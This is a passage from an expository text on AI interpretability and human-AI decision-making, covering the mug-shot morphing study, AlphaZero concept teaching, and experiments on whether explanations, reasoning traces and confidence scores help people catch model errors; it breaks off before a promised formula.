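Grooming and facial heaviness both predicted the judges' real decisions. The jailing rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the quarter with the heaviest faces than for the quarter with the thinnest.

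### The Rorschach test problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan feared that morphed faces might work like a Rorschach test, in which a person's description of an ink blot reveals more about the person than about the blot. If they had studied the pairs themselves and come up with "well-groomed", nobody could have known whether the idea came from the network or from their own imagination.

They therefore left the naming to people who had no part in the research. Three assistants who did not know the findings sorted the comments into groups. Another 343 people rated real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers tested "heavy-faced" the same way.

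The separate ratings are stronger evidence than the agreement. Fifty people may share a stereotype of what a criminal looks like and see it in any pair of faces, but a stereotype alone would not correlate with the network's output on thousands of real photographs. The correlation could still come from something associated with grooming, but it remained after the researchers controlled for signs of drug problems, poor mental health and poverty, which rules out some explanations.

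The two named features capture only a small part of what the network learned. Alone, they explain about 6% of the variation in its predictions. Adding them to the features already known raises the share explained from 22% to 27%. Further rounds could name more features, though matching the pairs gets harder with each additional feature they have to share.

The researchers also set aside 19,009 cases, which they analyzed only after a journal had accepted the paper, and the main findings held up. In a separate experiment, they attached morphed faces at random to invented case files and asked online participants to act as the judge. The participants were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This suggests that appearance itself can influence the decision, but no one has tested this on real judges.

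Fifteen staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society took part in a smaller test. When asked what judges go by, they mentioned no aspect of appearance except race. When they compared real mug shots, their guesses predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the network did (R² of 0.0165 versus 0.0166). Combining the two gave an R² of 0.0338, slightly more than the sum, so the staff and the network seem to have used different cues. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the network's pattern could add to what experienced people already know.

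The method requires many recorded cases of a behaviour that a model can predict, rich data about those cases, such as images or text, and a way to generate realistic variants of the data. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest using it on news stories, share prices and X-rays, but not to find out why American presidents use nuclear weapons in war, because there are too few cases. Coup forecasters may also have too few cases.

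Naming a pattern is hard even with enough data. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a network that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could, but its developers could not isolate the physical defects behind the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan also acknowledge that their own method cannot produce an entirely new concept, because it relies on people to name the pattern.

### Chess ideas without names

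People can sometimes learn a pattern without having a name for it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that it had still learned much that corresponds to human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

Other results suggest that such programs also contain patterns that are unfamiliar to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50% to 65% in the deeper layers.

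In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such unfamiliar patterns and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They used both parts of AlphaZero: a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search through possible continuations.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably call for something that the program learned late in its training.
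2. For each position, they recorded the network's activations along the continuation that the search preferred and along some worse ones.
3. They looked for a short description of the difference, in the form of a list of numbers v that solves this problem:

make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every move t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation after move t of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is the activation after the same number of moves of a worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and keeping it small makes most of the entries zero. An all-zero list does not count as a solution. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.

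Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Along the preferred continuation it is (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and along a worse one it is (1, 2) and then (2, 2). The list v = (1, 0) works because it gives the preferred continuation a higher value at each move, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The list (0, 1) fails at the first move, where it gives 1 against 2. The "concept" that v picks out is whatever the first number represents. The layers that Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 numbers each.

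This produced many candidate concepts, including well-known ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers first filtered out concepts that another program couldn't learn. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

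The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from patterns in the activations that AlphaZero's games produced, and then from those that grandmasters' games produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters. The filter measures what occurs in grandmasters' games, and those games may leave out ideas that grandmasters know but seldom have a chance to use.

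### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters who took part had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and calculations for the same puzzles, but no name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

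| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, and without that weakness a later queen sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". He or she went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

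*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a failed attempt to teach a grandmaster a concept that involved accepting a loss of material in return for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a puzzle afterwards because of a reply that AlphaZero's calculations showed to be harmless. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players followed habit rather than what they had learned.

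The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

The study also had no comparison group. The grandmasters might have improved only because an hour with AlphaZero's solutions taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who look for unobvious moves all the time. They could have tested it as they did with the programs, by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. That would have required more time from some of the best players in the world.

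### Stating what experts cannot

Sometimes people already use a pattern but cannot describe it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cho, Funk and colleagues tested whether a language model could describe such knowledge well enough for beginners to use it (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, 2026).

Researchers gave the language model GPT-4o 320 conversations between maths tutors and primary-school pupils. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o then wrote out the steps experts seemed to follow. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier team drew up by interviewing four expert tutors.

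People with no experience of tutoring maths, in groups of 85 to 99, then saw the same three examples of expert replies. All but one group also received written guidance. Afterwards, each person replied to five new mistakes. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged over how useful and how caring the replies were.

| Guidance | Gap to experts |
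|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, any number | −0.09 |

Only the last kind of guidance did significantly better than the experts' own. The conversations seem to explain the improvement, since the steps GPT-4o produced from its general knowledge of teaching were no better than the experts'. Limiting the guidance to three steps removed the benefit.

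The replies were more caring, but there was no significant difference in usefulness. GPT-4o's guide had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement among ten possible strategies. The experts may therefore have known that encouragement matters but not given it enough prominence. Cho and colleagues also used GPT-4o to score the replies, and a model may give higher scores to replies that follow its own advice. They report similar findings with other language models.

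### Models as teachers

In these studies, researchers acted as intermediaries between the model and the learner. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people about itself directly. Over a long conversation, it would infer what the learner knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations to fit. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, invent a word for a new concept, and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability.

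This is still a proposal. Kim and colleagues admit that it depends on the model's cooperation, so methods that examine the network directly may suit high-stakes safety work better. A conversation may also leave out important behaviour. The approach is hard to evaluate because each learner's replies shape the explanation, so no two learners get the same one.

Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher whose success depends on the student's comprehension. That rules out judging an explanation by how convincing it sounds, and it requires a way to measure comprehension. The mug-shot and chess studies measured it by testing whether learners could predict the model's output in new cases. This simple test works with any teaching method and for patterns that nobody can put into words.

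### What helped people learn

The learners in the mug-shot and chess studies could compare cases, find out the right answer and try again on new material. The clearest evidence that comparison helps comes from an earlier part of the mug-shot study, in which people failed to learn. Before making any morphs, Ludwig and Mullainathan showed people 50 pairs of real mug shots, with the same kind of bonus and the right answer after every pair. These people were right only 51.4% of the time. Two real faces differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the judge's decision, so people can't learn what to look for from the right answer alone.

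The comparison is not entirely fair, because the task with real photographs was harder. The right answer there was the judge's actual decision, which even the network could rank correctly only 62.5% of the time. In the morphed pairs, the right answer was the network's own prediction, and the researchers had deliberately made the difference large. Still, practice and being told the right answers were not enough for people to learn the pattern without well-chosen pairs.

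The tutoring study also supports this. GPT-4o produced the best guidance when it could compare a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake. The people who used that guidance had worked examples but no feedback on their own replies, so feedback may matter less when someone has already described the pattern. None of the studies varied comparison, feedback and description separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

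An analyst who wants to learn what drives a model's unrest forecasts could use the same method. A colleague would prepare pairs of district reports that differ as little as possible but get very different forecasts. The analyst would guess which report in each pair got the higher forecast, check the answer, and write down a rule after a few dozen pairs. A test on new pairs would then show whether the rule works. The test should not be too short, because someone who guesses will get at least seven out of ten pairs right about 17% of the time, but at least 35 out of 50 less than 1% of the time.

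The new pairs should include real reports, because a rule learned from edited ones may describe differences that rarely occur in practice. A high score would show only that the analyst can predict the forecasts. The people who learned to spot grooming, for example, were learning to predict a network trained on judges' decisions, including any mistakes the judges made.

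## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when the output is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both abilities by asking 1,250 people online to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Four of the five groups had help from a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Two groups used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two used a model with eight. Only one of the two groups using each model saw its weights. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models agreed on nearly all the prices, so the groups with a model differed mainly in how much of it they could see.

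People who saw the two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. For ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not. Another 750 people did the task with prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the result was the same.

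Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was the cause. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference between people who could see the weights and people who couldn't. The weight for bathrooms had already been on the screen, but it helped only people who had noticed the extra bathrooms.

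### Explanations that increase agreement

Other early experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in those experiments had been much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model and its explanations 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such a model more often will raise their score, even if they understand nothing about it.

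Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answering logic questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 for each version of each task. Everyone who had the model saw its recommendation and its confidence that it was right, as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, calculated with LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had adapted or written.

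On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, they improved accuracy by about 5% even when the model was wrong. People could easily spot most of the model's mistakes on books, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

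Better explanations did not solve the problem. People's accuracy on the reviews did not improve significantly when a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand. Showing the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure did not help either, although people then agreed with the unsure model less often. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer.

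### Making people think first

People may hardly read explanations, and if so, a design that makes them think could help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated model, which was right for 75% of the meals, suggested replacements and explained how much each one reduced the carbohydrate and how similar it was in flavour.

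Some of the 199 people in the analysis saw the suggestion and explanation right away. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*. They had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Condition | All meals | Meals where the model was wrong |
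|---|---|---|
| No model | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

People given an immediate explanation followed the model's mistakes 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing designs. Forcing therefore reduced overreliance, but people with no model still did much better on the meals the model got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting.

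The forcing designs also did not improve the overall score. Since the model was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the table implies that when the model was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and about 67% with forcing. Rejecting more good suggestions seems to have offset the gain from rejecting more bad ones.

### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that these failures occur because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their example, a model is asked whether there is a way through a maze. If the model's answer is only "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the model also marks a route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computing also have solutions that are quick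 to check but may take an enormous search to find.

A heat map of a skin lesion gives a doctor a clue about what the model used, but doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right. Suppose a model classifies a mole as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and the map highlights the mole's uneven border. Melanomas often have uneven borders, but some harmless growths do too, so the diagnosis is as uncertain as it was before. The doctor must still weigh the border, the colour and the patient's history, and may still need a biopsy. If the map highlighted a ruler next to the mole, the doctor would have good reason to distrust the model. But the mole could still be a melanoma, and the doctor would have to start the diagnosis from scratch.

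The kind of explanation therefore matters less than the task. Fok and Weld compare two texts with highlighted phrases. In a reliable article about Einstein, readers can confirm his birthplace from the highlighted words that state it. In a film review, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough to show whether the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may call it terrible in the last line.

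An explanation that makes checking easy can help even when the model is usually wrong. If a model is right with probability q, a person working alone is right with probability h, and the person can always tell whether the model's answer is right, then together they are right with probability

q + (1 − q)h

provided that the model's successes are no more common on the cases the person finds easy. With a model that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time, the result is 82%. The gain is small, but it comes from a model that nobody would use alone.

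This account also makes faithfulness less important for a single decision. A marked route through a maze proves that there is a way out, even if the model didn't find the exit by following it, while a faithful list of a thousand weights doesn't show whether the model's answer is right. Faithfulness still matters to people who are checking whether a model relies on shortcuts or will work in other settings.

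As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judge that in 24 of these, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those 24, people and the model together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without explanations. In all five comparisons where the explanation did allow verification, people and the model together did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, and some of the classifications must have been matters of judgement.

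### Paying for the effort

Experiments that vary how hard it is to check a model's answer provide stronger evidence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave 731 people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated model identified the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route in its explanation crossed a wall.

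The researchers treat overreliance as a choice rather than a fixed human weakness. A simple version of their argument is that checking is worthwhile if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the check will turn a wrong answer into a right one, b is the value of a right answer, and c is the effort of checking. An explanation can lower c. If it does not lower c by much, many people will accept the model's answer with or without it.

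They tested this in several ways.

- *Harder mazes.* With no explanation, people accepted more wrong answers as the mazes grew. A highlighted route made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the maze unaided takes much longer than tracing a route.
- *Harder explanations.* Some people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of a highlighted line. They accepted wrong exits as often as people with no explanation.
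- *Easier explanations.* When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit.
- *Higher pay.* People accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. If a check corrects one answer in five, it is worth 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower.

The researchers had expected the highlighted route to help in the middle-sized mazes too, but it did not. The result for the written route is the most useful one for anyone who designs explanations. The written route contained the same information as the highlighted line, so how much an explanation helped depended on the work needed to use it.

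Few decisions in medicine or intelligence can be checked as easily as a path through a maze. Fok and Weld note that no explanation can verify a prediction that someone will be rearrested, because the outcome partly depends on events that have not happened yet. The same is true of a 30% forecast of unrest. But an explanation may make part of the forecast easy to check. If it lists six incidents last week as the main basis for the number, the analyst can look them up.

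### Named concepts in medicine and blackjack

One newer approach, the concept bottleneck model, explains its answers in terms that people already use. It is a neural network that first scores named concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale" for a photograph of skin, and then calculates its answer from those scores alone. A user can correct a score and see whether the answer changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with clinicians and with card players.

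Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. Using it, the clinicians were right 78% of the time. But they all had both the model and the concepts, so the result does not show whether either helped.

The clinicians could use sliders to change the concept scores. They agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time when they left the sliders alone, and with its first diagnosis 66% of the time when they moved them. The second figure is closer to how often the model was right. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using the sliders helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree, but clinicians may equally have moved the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

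Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes to the concepts altered the model's diagnosis. The changes tended to make the concept scores more accurate, but the diagnoses mostly did not improve. The model evidently weighted the concepts differently than the clinicians expected. A list of familiar terms can hide this difference, because a person who agrees with every term may assume that the model also combines them sensibly.

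In the second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. One version of the model was right about 99% of the time and the other about 81%. Some players saw only the suggestions, while others also saw the concepts, which included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. With the better model, players who saw the concepts made the right move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for those who didn't. With the worse model, the figures were 81% and 78%.

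This improvement was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which is weak evidence in a study with many comparisons. Players who saw the concepts also agreed with the model more often. Players can do better just by agreeing more with a model that is almost never wrong, so the result does not show that anyone caught a mistake. Being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy, and Furby and colleagues conclude that greater agreement did not lead to significantly better decisions.

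### Reasoning written by language models

A language model's written reasoning may leave out what led to the answer, but a reader can still check whether each step follows from the last. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they could not easily solve themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

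Five groups of 25 people saw the model's answer. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
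| Argument in favour | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The full reasoning reduced underreliance but did not help people catch mistakes. Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, but the table does not support this for the full reasoning.

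The arguments on both sides produced the best figure for wrong answers, 47% compared with 54%, but each figure in that column is based on only about 100 judgements, so a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance. The idea is worth testing in a larger trial, because a case against the answer at least gives the reader somewhere to look for a mistake.

The layout of the reasoning may matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Some formats went step by step, while others began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones. They planted a single error in some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked people to find it. People preferred the formats with plans and sub-problems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain steps. They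 were also more likely to mistake correct reasoning for wrong in the formats they preferred.

Planted errors are easier to study than many real ones because they have a definite location. For example, if a model misunderstands the question, each step of its reasoning may still follow from the one before, so the error may not be in any single step.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who talked to a language model before answering were more accurate than the model alone, even though they could ask it about the weak points. In 72 conversations, however, the person reached the right answer although the model's guess was wrong.

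Citations make a model's answer easier to check than its reasoning does, because a reader can open a source and look for the claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), as described by Palod and colleagues, found in an experiment with general-knowledge questions that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in the model's text had the same effect as sources, presumably because a contradiction is easy to see and shows that at least one of the statements is false. An analyst who asks a model to summarise 400 messages would therefore do well to ask for the message behind each claim. The benefit depends on the analyst reading those messages and on the sources being reliable.

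### Stated confidence

A model's confidence is the easiest aid to use, because people can read a percentage at a glance. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, showing people the model's confidence was enough for the person and model together to do better than either alone on all three tasks. But the researchers had first corrected the review models' confidence scores, which did not match how often the models were right. A model is *well calibrated* if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right.

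Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They asked 126 people to say which of three places a city photograph came from. Participants answered, saw a model's suggestion with its confidence, and answered again. The model was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

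| Average confidence | Gain in accuracy from the model | People who judged the confidence correctly as too low or too high |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (about right) | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% |

Overstated confidence led people to follow more wrong advice, and understated confidence led them to reject more right advice. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the model was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback during practice. About three-quarters of participants in the two badly calibrated groups recognised the problem, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. With the overconfident model, they followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, since knowing that the percentages were too high did not show them which answers were wrong.

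Even if a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, one in five of its answers with 80% confidence is wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the model's reliability but, for this reason, did not make their decisions more accurate. An analyst can use confidence to choose which forecasts to examine first, but needs other evidence to find the mistakes among them.

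### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Developers often ask users whether an explanation was helpful, because ratings are quicker to collect than evidence of better decisions. But higher ratings don't always mean better decisions. In the beer-review task of Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, when the model was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

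The results of Palod and colleagues suggest one reason. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so confused reasoning may have been a useful warning. A tidier explanation of the same wrong answer would have pleased readers more and removed the warning.

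Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divides a model's reasoning into self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, and can correct it without starting again. Users rated this format as significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary written reasoning. It should make checking easier, but the ratings don't measure whether people find more errors with it, and the people in Lim and colleagues' study preferred structured formats that helped them less.

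However, people need some trust in a model to benefit from it, since someone who rejected all of its answers would never accept a wrong one but would gain nothing from the model. Fok and Weld add that accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. Someone who is right 60% of the time should usually defer to a model that is right 99.999% of the time, and will occasionally accept a wrong answer as a result. Fok and Weld recommend judging people by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the model, or simply by how accurate the final decisions are.

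### Did the participants have what they needed?

Defenders of explanations can reply, with some justification, that many of these experiments withheld information that people would need to do well. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the model was, and gave them no feedback after practice, to keep trust from changing during the test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the odd apartments last so that participants would not lose faith in the model early, but this also prevented them from learning from its failures. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not verify the answers. If explanations work by making answers easier to check, an experiment that rules out most checking will mainly measure how persuasive the explanations are.

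The reply does not account for all the evidence. Bansal and colleagues showed people the model's confidence, told them after every review whether they had been right, and paid a bonus for beating the model, but explanations still added nothing. The feedback in Li and colleagues' second experiment did not improve decisions either, though people received it only during practice. However, a re-analysis of earlier experiments links explanations and feedback to synergy, so the combination should be tested further.

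Participants also seldom had facts that the model lacked. They saw the same reviews and mazes as the model, so an explanation could only help them reconsider evidence they already had. An analyst with local contacts may have new information, and an explanation can help them judge whether the contacts' reports add anything to the forecast. The experiments on mazes, meals and reviews did not test this use.

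## Can a pattern be trusted on its track record alone?

If explanations seldom help people catch a model's mistakes, a hospital might do better to test the model thoroughly and then use it without explanations. Defenders of this view often compare opaque models to drugs. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain.

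### The comparison with drugs

The argument runs as follows.

1. Medicine understands the causes of disease only in part, so doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works.
2. A randomised trial, which gives a treatment to some patients at random and compares them with the rest, can show that the treatment works without showing why.
3. Tests on new cases can establish in the same way that a model is accurate.
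4. Doctors should therefore accept a well-tested model for the task it passed, and should not swap it for a less accurate one that they can explain.

Explanations have sometimes been a worse guide than trials. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until trials disproved the theory. Doctors' judgement can also be opaque. A clinician who adapts a standard treatment to an older patient with several illnesses relies on associations from experience, which colleagues cannot inspect and may never have tested.

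The weakest step is the comparison between a drug trial and a test of accuracy. A trial measures what happens to patients who get the drug, while most tests of models measure only whether the output matches a known answer. The pneumonia models that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk accurately predicted who died under existing care. They would have passed a test on new patients from the same hospitals, but could have failed badly in a trial that used their predictions to decide whom to send home. Defenders of the comparison accept this, and want regulators to approve a model only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

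A drug's track record also transfers to new hospitals better than a model's does, because a pill contains the same compound everywhere, while a model's input depends on the local scanners and how the staff keep records.

### Trust in a reliable process

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) made a general argument, which they call *computational reliabilism*, for trusting opaque computer programs. Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the eye works. Durán and Formanek were writing about computer simulations and named four sources of evidence that a program is reliable: tests against known solutions and real data, checks that a result does not depend on one doubtful assumption, a history of successes and failures with similar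 methods, and the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the theory to medicine. They argue that explaining an opaque model with a second program does not solve the problem of trust, because doctors then need a reason to trust the second program. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, and the saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomised the network support it. It does not apply to models that can be understood without a second program, such as the three-rule list for predicting rearrest.

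Under computational reliabilism, as Durán (2025) describes it in *Beyond transparency*, a model's reliability depends on whether its concepts fit the science of its subject and whether other experts have examined and repeated the results, as well as on its score. He discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them from people without convictions. It reached an AUC of 0.95. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, so it had apparently found a real regularity in the original photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects crime with people's faces.

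Even a perfect score on a harder test, with photographs from other places, would show only that the network could predict who had a conviction or was wanted, not who commits crimes. Police and judges may themselves react to faces, as the mug-shot study suggested. A person needs to know something about how courts and police work to notice this gap, and the score does not provide that knowledge.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the theory to people and models working together. They treat past synergy, where the two together did better than either alone, as evidence that the combination is a reliable process. This gives an outsider, such as a patient, a reason to accept its answers. Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Nobody can improve on a model that is always right, and a person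 who is right 52% of the time and a model that is right 54% of the time might show synergy by reaching 56% together, which is still poor.

Synergy may also cost more than it is worth. If L stands for the error rate, Ferrario and colleagues define the net gain as

min(L_human, L_model) − L_together − λc

where c is the cost of working together and λ is the improvement that an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose the person is wrong in 20% of cases, the model in 15% and the two together in 13%, and that working together takes five extra minutes per case. A hospital that demands half a percentage point per minute needs an improvement of 2.5 points, so a gain of 2 points is too small.

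### Answers that anyone can check

Some outputs need no track record. In July 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which they had found with the AI system Claude Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn each point into another point using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, it held that if such a map keeps neighbouring points apart, it keeps all points apart. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog *What's new*, gives the map in full:

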